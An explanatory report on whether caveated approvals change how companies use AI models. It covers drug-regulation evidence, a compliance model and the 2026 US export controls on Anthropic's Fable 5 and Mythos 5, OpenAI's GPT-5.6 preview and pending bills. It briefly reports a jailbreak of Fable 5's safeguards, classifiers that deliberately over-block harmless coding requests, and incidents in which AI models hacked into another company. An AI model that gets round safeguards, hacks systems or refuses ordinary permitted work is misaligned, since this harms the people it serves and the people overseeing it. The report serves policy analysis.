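# Do approvals with warnings and conditions change how companies use AI models?

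## What a caveated approval is and how it could change behaviour

A caveated approval is permission to release a product that comes with a warning, a limit on use or a duty still to be met. Drug regulators routinely issue them. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new medicine, it also reviews the label's wording and may order further trials or restrict supply. A government that reviews artificial intelligence can do the same. This became a practical matter in 2026. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic's Claude Fable, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems), returned to the market that year with new guardrails after weeks offline under US export controls.

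Refusing to approve a product loses its benefits, and approving it without caveats ignores whatever the tests left uncertain. Approving it with caveats can avoid both problems, but a caveat reduces harm only if someone acts differently because of it, and that is often someone other than the company that applied for the approval.

A caveated approval involves four parties. The regulator grants the approval and writes or negotiates the caveats. The developer builds the model, as a manufacturer makes a drug. The deployer is the company or institution that uses the model in its work, such as a bank that runs its customer service on it. The end user types the questions or receives the answers. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds a fifth group, the people on whom an organisation uses a system, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with software. They often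 do not know about the system, let alone any warning attached to it, so they depend on the deployer to heed the warning.

### How far a prescriber resembles a deployer

Most of the evidence on caveats comes from medicine, where the prescriber's role is roughly similar to the deployer's in AI. The two roles match well in some respects. Both prescribers and deployers work with a product they did not make and cannot fully test, and both decide what to use it for, including purposes the maker never studied. They also weigh an immediate benefit against a risk they know mostly from documents.

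Doctors and companies make very different decisions, though. A doctor is a licensed professional who decides about one patient at a time, while a company builds a general-purpose model into many products and may affect millions of people with a single decision. This could make caveats more effective, since one compliance officer can apply a restriction across all of those products at once. But changing course is also more expensive for a company, which may have to rebuild a product, than for a doctor, who can write a different prescription.

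An AI model is also more likely than a drug to change after it is tested. The pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that companies along the distribution chain can alter a model's risks by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) or by wrapping it in additional software. A warning about the tested model may therefore describe the deployed one poorly.

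Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval also depends on institutions that developed alongside the FDA and oversee prescribers, above all the medical profession and the courts that hear injury claims. They argue that comparable institutions for AI deployers are still at an early stage. Deployers may also lack the expertise to test a model and access to the developer's proprietary information about it. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors have an obligation to the patient and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug they think unhelpful, whereas an employer or a bank has no similar professional duty to the applicants its software rejects. Evidence from prescribers therefore probably overstates how much a warning alone would change companies' behaviour. A hospital, which has a purchasing department and lawyers, is more comparable to these companies than a doctor in private practice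 is.

### Four kinds of caveat

Caveats differ in what they demand and, more importantly, in whom they bind.

| Kind of caveat | Example | Whom it binds | What the deployer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label | The developer, who must publish it | Anything; the caveat is advisory |
| Limit on use or access | A ban on certain uses, or supply only to certified buyers | The deployer, or the developer who must refuse to supply | Only what the condition permits |
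| Staged release | Access for a small group of vetted customers before everyone else | The developer, who controls the list | Wait, or join on the terms of the stage |
| Duty to study further | A trial that the maker must complete after approval | The developer | Carry on as before until results arrive |

A warning or a duty to conduct further studies can leave the deployer free to use the model as it chooses. The duty to conduct studies may not even change the developer's conduct much. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the manufacturers had fulfilled 26 of 85 postmarketing study commitments (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review. Meanwhile, doctors prescribed the drugs on the evidence already available.

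A limit on use can be a written rule or a physical obstacle. The FDA's strictest drug safety programmes, known as REMS, can stop a pharmacy from dispensing a drug until the prescriber has certified. AI developers can build similar obstacles when customers use a model through the developer's own servers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) notes that this arrangement leaves the provider with a large degree of control. Developers have no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run independently, so limits on its use depend in practice on users' willingness to comply and any later court action.

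### Proposals for an FDA-style gate

The idea of licensing AI like drugs is several years old, and writers who invoke the FDA do not all want the same thing. Carpenter and Ezell give the most careful definition of approval regulation, which is a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Labels are part of this process because they include results from the required experiments and the regulator reviews the proposed wording before approval. After approval, the regulator can demand changes to the label, order new trials or withdraw the product.

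They also explain why drug companies tend to behave well with the regulator. A firm earns more from new products than from old ones, so it always has another application coming and wants to keep the agency's good opinion. That incentive applies to AI developers but hardly to deployers, who have no application pending and may never deal with the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for an FDA for AI exist yet, and they do not propose one. They argue that regulators would struggle to decide what counts as a new model, to estimate the probability of harms nobody has seen, and to detect unapproved activity. But they leave open that experience with lighter rules could create these conditions, as it did for drugs over most of a century.

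*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a much more detailed scheme, modelled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree a list of requirements and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. A successful applicant would receive a "model deployment card" setting out the permitted conditions of deployment, and any other deployment would be illegal. The card could also require outside monitoring or emergency shutdown procedures.

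A second document, the instructions for continued safety, would cover the period after release. The certified firm would repeat capability tests as techniques improved, report incidents and submit to inspections, and the regulator could fine it or revoke the certificate. If a model failed a requirement, the applicant could change the model, which would mean repeating many of the tests, or change the planned deployment environment. *Certified Safe* says applicants may prefer to change the environment. A doubtful model could then be approved with conditions on its use, and safety would depend on whether those conditions were followed.

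The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would give deployers more responsibility than the other proposals would. It recommends one approval gate for foundation models (general models on which others build) and another for their use in high-risk fields. FDA rules similarly require further approval when a manufacturer puts off-the-shelf software into a critical device for which it hasn't been approved. A model meant for an energy system would also need approval from the energy regulator, though its earlier clearance would make this easier to get. Deployers in high-risk areas would carry out their own risk assessments, and all deployers would have to disclose incidents and suspend a model that proved harmful. The institute suggests tightly controlled access, in effect a staged release, until auditors are ready to do their part. It interviewed 20 experts for the paper and acknowledges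 that many of them may already have favoured the FDA model.

The AI Now Institute does not endorse creating a new agency. It finds that FDA methods suit particular applications better than base models, since nobody can list all the uses of a general system in advance. It also observes that the FDA has the most power before approval and much less once a product is on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly finds that the FDA's monitoring of AI medical devices after release is structurally weaker than its review before release. This is a problem for caveated approvals, which postpone part of the regulator's work until after release. The FDA is nevertheless considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices and to rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical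 Devices* (2026).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual alternative to immediate licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance.

Bills in Congress have so far concentrated on developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that did not directly cover most deployers. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on Senate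 talks about a duty of care for developers and a government power to block releases, subject to challenge in federal court. If Congress legislates along these lines, caveats will reach deployers mainly through what developers publish, permit and refuse.

### The case against approval

Critics of these schemes object to requiring approval at all. Castro rejects the comparison with drugs in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. He argues that a drug physically intervenes in the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards rather than making speakers ask permission first. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has caused years of disputes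 over delay.

Castro's other objections are practical. Developers produce new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft. Officials with a veto would be tempted to use it for political ends, and companies would try to please them. Foreign developers would continue anyway, and Americans could download their open-weight models. Holding back a model also wouldn't fix the insecure software that makes AI-assisted hacking dangerous. Castro would instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

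The Cato Institute also worries about politics, and adds that a regulator may come to serve the largest firms in its industry. It criticises informal control most sharply. The 2026 White House process was voluntary in name, but Cato argues that it worked as a licensing system without published standards, written reasons or a route of appeal. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but considers it better than such informal control, because a statutory agency must at least decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Cato wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks.

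Supporters have answers to some of these objections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contends that a general approval regime would be legally and constitutionally sound. The AI Now Institute is less certain, and suggests that requiring approval before a product is sold may be safer under the First Amendment than requiring it before the product is marketed. On foreign competition, Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and then moved towards the American standard, but they agree that uneven rules abroad would constrain any national scheme. On delay, the critics have the stronger argument, at least for now. Even *Certified Safe*, which borrows the FAA's procedure, lists the cost to American leadership in AI among the challenges that would need significant further work.

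Caveats weaken the objection about delay, since the product reaches the market while questions remain open, but they strengthen the objection about discretion, because officials can negotiate conditions privately with one company more easily than they can negotiate a published standard. The objection about foreign models also has some force, as a deployer who finds the conditions on an American model burdensome can look for another model.

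### A rule for when deployers heed a caveat

The economics of deterrence treats compliance as a matter of costs and expected losses. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a deployer heeds a caveat when

c < d·s·H + q·F

where

- c is the cost of heeding the caveat, in money, delay or lost business;
- d is the fall in the probability of harm that heeding would bring, as the deployer sees it;
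- H is the total loss if the harm occurs, and s is the share of that loss that the deployer would bear;
- q is the chance that somebody catches a breach, and F is the penalty.

For example, a caveat might call for human review of an AI service, which a company could add for $50,000. The company believes the review would lower the probability of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $100,000, twice the cost, so society as a whole would gain. But the company expects to bear only a fifth of the loss, with customers and others bearing the rest, and there is no penalty for skipping the review. Its own expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $20,000, which is less than the review costs, so it ignores the caveat.

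| Situation | d | s | q·F | Benefit to the deployer | Heeds at c = $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.2 | $0 | $20,000 | No |
| More liability | 1% | 0.6 | $0 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Enforcement: q = 0.1, F = $400,000 | 1% | 0.2 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| A more persuasive warning | 3% | 0.2 | $0 | $60,000 | Yes |

Information changes the deployer's estimate of d, liability changes s, and enforcement changes q and F. Because d is multiplied by s, information has more effect when liability is heavier. If a warning raises the deployer's estimate of d from 0.5% to 1%, it adds $10,000 to the benefit when s is 0.2 and $30,000 when s is 0.6. A deployer who bears none of the loss has no financial reason to act on a warning, however alarming.

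Enforcement adds a separate term, the expected penalty q·F. A deployer who thinks the warning is nonsense, and so sets d at zero, will still comply if q·F exceeds $50,000. The difficulty is detecting violations, and *Certified Safe* notes that evasion is more likely when firms are unlikely to be caught. In the example, if q fell from 10% to 1%, the penalty would have to rise from $400,000 to $4 million to have the same effect. The AI Now Institute observes that the largest technology companies already treat regulatory fines as a budget item.

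Deployers may not know what s is, because liability is often unclear. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that clear liability is a key driver of compliance, and attributes much of the slow uptake of clinical AI to uncertainty about who would be liable. A caveat can also change s. Under American failure-to-warn law, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescriber has generally met its duty to warn. A warning on a label may therefore both inform the deployer and shift some of the liability to it.

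The rule leaves out several reasons why a company might follow or ignore a caveat. Companies care about their reputation, and some people follow a warning because they think it would be wrong not to. A company can also have a reason to ignore a caveat if a customer or insurer pays more for the use it discourages. The rule assumes that somebody at the company has read the caveat and passed it to the people who build the product. It also gives the deployer only two options, although the deployer can often switch to a different model. The rule doesn't apply where the developer's servers block a forbidden use, because the deployer then has no decision to make. Compliance also doesn't prove that a caveat was wise, because a large enough penalty could make the company spend $150,000 to prevent an expected loss of $100,000.

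### How to tell whether a warning worked

To find out what a warning did, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Regulators seldom issue warnings at random, so researchers usually use an interrupted time series in place of an experiment. This design compares the level and trend of a behaviour before and after a dated event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for interventions that begin at a clearly defined time. They urge researchers to specify beforehand what kind of change they expect, which many studies fail to do.

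Imagine that 400 companies use a certain model to screen job applications in January, and that the number grows by 10 a month to reach 510 in December. The developer then issues a warning against this use. In the following January the count is 460, and from then on it grows by only 4 a month, ending the second year at 504. The standard regression for such data is

Y = a + b₁·t + b₂·X + b₃·X·(t − 13)

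where Y is the number of companies, t is the month counted from the start, and X is 0 before the warning and 1 from month 13 onwards. Here a is 390 and b₁, the old trend, is 10. The old trend would have given 520 companies in month 13, so b₂, the change in level, is −60. The change in slope, b₃, is −6. By month 24 the old trend would have produced 630 companies, and the shortfall has grown to 126.

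Comparing yearly averages would miss all this. The mean rose from 455 in the first year to 482 in the second, which would suggest that the warning had no effect or even increased use. Where use was already falling, the same comparison would overstate the warning's effect. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* cautions that simple before-and-after studies may overestimate the effect of regulatory action for this reason, and that more robust designs have tended to find smaller or mixed effects.

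The main weakness of an interrupted time series is that something else may happen at the same time as the change being studied. The FDA's boxed warning on montelukast, an asthma drug, coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* notes that the method cannot fully separate their effects. The study found that use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising, and concluded that the pandemic probably did not explain the change in montelukast use. A comparison series of this kind is the standard remedy. *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* likewise compared ambrisentan with a related drug, bosentan.

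The evidence is stronger still when a measure is introduced and later withdrawn, because coincidence is unlikely to explain both the change and its reversal. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* describes how chronically ill patients' use of medicines immediately fell by half when New Hampshire's Medicaid programme limited them to three reimbursed drugs. About a year later, the state replaced the limit with a $1 charge per prescription, and use rose almost to its old level.

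AI will be harder to study by this method. New models appear every few months, so a warning about one may well coincide with the launch of its successor. The method also needs data on use over time. Pharmacies and insurers routinely record prescriptions, but the AI Now Institute notes that even identifying where AI systems are in use remains a significant gap.

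## Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: conditional clearance in 2026

In June and July 2026, the US government kept new models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the general market, then allowed their release on conditions. It had no AI licensing law and relied instead on export controls against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Its agencies were still designing the voluntary review that President Donald Trump had ordered for such models.

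### The executive order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's client briefing, reports that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

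*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" would get it early.

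Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access, so an ordinary customer could wait much longer than a month.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it puts no new duties on companies that use AI models. It directs agencies to help some of these companies, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

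### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic voluntarily limited access to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

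Three days later the government placed both models under export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using the models. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

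American companies therefore lost access to models that the order still allowed them to use. A supplier can limit who uses a product only as precisely as it can check who its users are.

Specialists disputed whether the risk justified the government's action. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including competitors' models, could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a China-linked group but attributes it only to anonymous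 sources.

On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were selected. Fable 5 remained offline, even though it had more safeguards. Officials probably accepted a list of approved users in place of technical safeguards because they could see who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

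The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore those channels as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

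Anthropic published four commitments with the announcement:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release.
- It will notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
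- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for frontier developers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a shorter account of the deal. According to The Next Web, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Neither account includes deadlines or a penalty for failure. Researchers could not track most of these promises the way they tracked drug companies' postmarketing commitments, because the promises do not specify what would count as fulfilling them.

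Anthropic also worked with the government to train a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

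This over-blocking is partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had already made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

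### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents three of them: the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap, fast Luna. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The preview covered all three models, so companies outside the group had to wait even for Luna.

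Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it notified officials. AsiaOne reported that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, could use Sol, and that OpenAI had named none of them. Quartz described a government-curated list that went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. The order gives developers the option of choosing early partners together with the government, but nothing in it makes general release depend on the government's consent.

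CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on July 9, thirteen days after the preview started.

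OpenAI complied, calling the preview the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The government had recently shut down Anthropic's models, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The shutdown probably made a request to OpenAI harder to refuse, which supports the Cato Institute's complaint that the process was voluntary only in name.

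### Who had to act

Nearly every condition in these cases bound the developer.

| Date | Condition | Who had to act | Effect on deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for foreign nationals | Anthropic | All customers lost both models |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 for selected US organisations only | Anthropic, with government approval | More than 100 organisations regained access; the rest waited |
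| June 26 | GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners only | OpenAI, at the government's request | The partners went through vetting; the rest waited until July 9 |
| June 30 | Stricter classifier on Fable 5 | Anthropic | More harmless coding requests went to an older model |
| June 30 | Early government access, information sharing, joint research, work on standards | Anthropic | No immediate change, though testing could delay later models |

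The published terms do not call for deployers, such as banks or software companies, to use the models more carefully. The developer applied the conditions on its own servers, so deployers could not ignore them. Officials therefore did not need to persuade deployers of any danger or threaten them with fines.

This is an advantage if the aim is to keep a capability away from attackers, but deployers learn little from it. Suppose a company's programmers find that Fable 5 keeps passing their debugging requests to Opus 4.8. They know that a classifier flagged the requests, and they may reasonably assume it was wrong, since Anthropic has announced that it often will be. They don't learn whether their product is risky or what to change. They may also have to test the product on both models, because some requests will now go to the older one.

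GPT-5.6 customers faced similar interruptions. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block some legitimate work during the preview and pause other answers while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity could also lead to a review of the customer's account, which gives deployers some reason to change their behaviour, if only to avoid looking like attackers. OpenAI was also developing safety controls that business customers could operate themselves, as well as access rules matched to the risk of a customer or task. These would return some decisions to deployers.

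### What customers did

There is much less evidence about customers than about the two developers. The Next Web says that a frozen flagship model means "paying customers routed elsewhere", but gives no figures. The announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI and the reports by Bove and Quartz contain no data on customers' responses. Companies may well have switched suppliers, arranged fallbacks and changed contracts because of the restrictions, but none of these accounts identifies a company that did any of these things.

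Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 between the suspension and July 1, so the halt in use during that period reflects what Anthropic did. To learn how deployers responded, a researcher would have to look at choices deployers were free to make, such as whether they returned to Fable 5 in July or paid for a second supplier they had not needed before.

The restriction began and ended on known dates, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, too short a time to establish the trend that an interrupted time series needs. Its use after it returned is also hard to interpret. Until July 7, many subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits at no extra charge, and after that they had to buy credits. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9. A fall in Fable 5's use in mid-July could therefore reflect its price, a new competitor, the stricter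 classifier or less trust that the model would stay available.

Data on how many suppliers each company uses would be more helpful. If companies that had relied on Anthropic added suppliers faster after June 12 than similar companies that had relied on other suppliers, the suspension would be a likely cause. This comparison might still understate the effect, because the GPT-5.6 preview showed OpenAI's customers that the same thing could happen to them.

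Lawyers' advice is weaker evidence, but it indicates what deployers were told. Taft told developers to work out whether their models might be covered, and suggested that the classified tests could later influence government purchasing. It advised hospitals, banks and utilities to watch for new cybersecurity directives, and businesses that use AI agents to check that they comply with existing computer fraud law. None of this advice covered how to use a model that had been through the review.

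### A review framework that deployers cannot read

The executive order's 60-day deadline expired on August 1. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through the framework on August 4 with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. She also reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that it was unclear whether the version discussed was final.

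Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, so no single office would be responsible. Companies were told that they should submit models close to their final form. Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

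The government has a partial justification for secrecy. The executive order requires a classified process for testing cyber capabilities and calls for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Attackers could use detailed results to choose which models to target, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. These arguments apply to the tests, the thresholds and the models themselves, but are much less persuasive for the procedure, such as who decides, how long each stage lasts and how a company can contest a decision. The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework, and Forlini found no clear explanation of why it chose not to. Possible reasons included national security and a wish to avoid outside comment.

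Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Forlini doubted that a secret process would inspire public confidence, particularly after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents. AsiaOne reported in June that Representative Lori Trahan had accused the administration of deciding company by company who gets a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight". Anthropic called for a durable, transparent process that would give cyber defenders and others certainty about access.

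For deployers, the main problem is that they cannot tell what a clearance means. Suppose a bank believes there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that would matter in its customer service. Suppose also that the government's review clears 90% of sound models but only 50% of flawed ones. News that the model has been through the review successfully should then lower the bank's estimate to about 6%:

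0.10 × 0.50 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.058

If the review looks only at hacking ability, however, it will clear models with this flaw as often as models without it, and the estimate should remain at 10%. These figures are invented, but a real bank would also not know whether the review checks for the flaw. The order's focus on cyber capabilities suggests that it looks only at hacking ability, though the framework's undefined "national security risks" could cover more. A bank that wrongly assumes the review checks for the flaw may drop a precaution, such as human review, that it would otherwise have kept.

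A caveat that deployers cannot read therefore cannot work as a warning, though it can still work as a constraint if the developer enforces it, as happened with the June conditions. Even then, a company cannot plan around rules it has not seen, so it can only guess whether its next model will arrive on time or whether it would qualify as a trusted partner.

Because the framework excludes open models, such a company can instead use one without waiting for approval. If enough deployers did this, the framework would push some use towards models that are harder to control. How many would do so depends on whether the open models are good enough for their purposes.

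Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, would be more useful as a warning. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If developers published the scores, a company deploying a model could compare them with its own exposure. But Anthropic says the scale is mainly meant to help developers and governments decide when to act, and it has not committed to telling customers every score.

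### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these improvised conditions with statutory ones. The proposals so far would make the process more predictable for developers, and most would make more information public, but they would place few requirements on deployers.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most fully worked out of them. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July that its sponsors had drawn it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers:

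- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government.
- Very large developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate.

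The transparency report would be the closest equivalent to a drug label. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require it to state the model's intended use and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions. Developers could not knowingly make false statements in it, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike a drug label, which the FDA must approve, the report would not need government approval of its wording before release. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, and could postpone publication while a model was available only under confidentiality obligations imposed for security reasons. Customers in a restricted preview might therefore use a model before its public report existed.

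The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The company that releases a model is therefore the one that deploys it, and a hospital that builds a service on the model would have no duty under the bill to read the report or obey the restrictions. States could still regulate how deployers and users employ AI, but the bill would stop them from adding their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

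The bill would affect deployers most through its emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing and challenge the order in court.

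The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have kept the model offline just as long. But under such an order, Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix, and would usually have had notice and a chance to fix it first. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, this procedure would be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might still argue that an export control rests on different grounds.

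Another House bill would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems.

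Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on October 16, would make it harder for the government to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports a threshold much like the FRONTIER Act's: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. But Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

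The draft takes deployers' interests into account in one respect, because the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public before doing so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court could therefore consider a deployer's loss of a product without any explicit instruction to consider the people its use might endanger. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

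Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. He also said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that the draft set too low a standard even as an opening offer.

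The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency for frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work. Unlike the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, it would let states adopt stronger protections.

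| Proposal | Main duties of developers | Who could stop a model | Position of deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency reports and incident reports for all; frameworks, audits and outside assessment for larger firms | The commerce secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | No federal duties; states may regulate their use of AI |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluation and security measures | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court weighs the harm that blocking a model would do to users |
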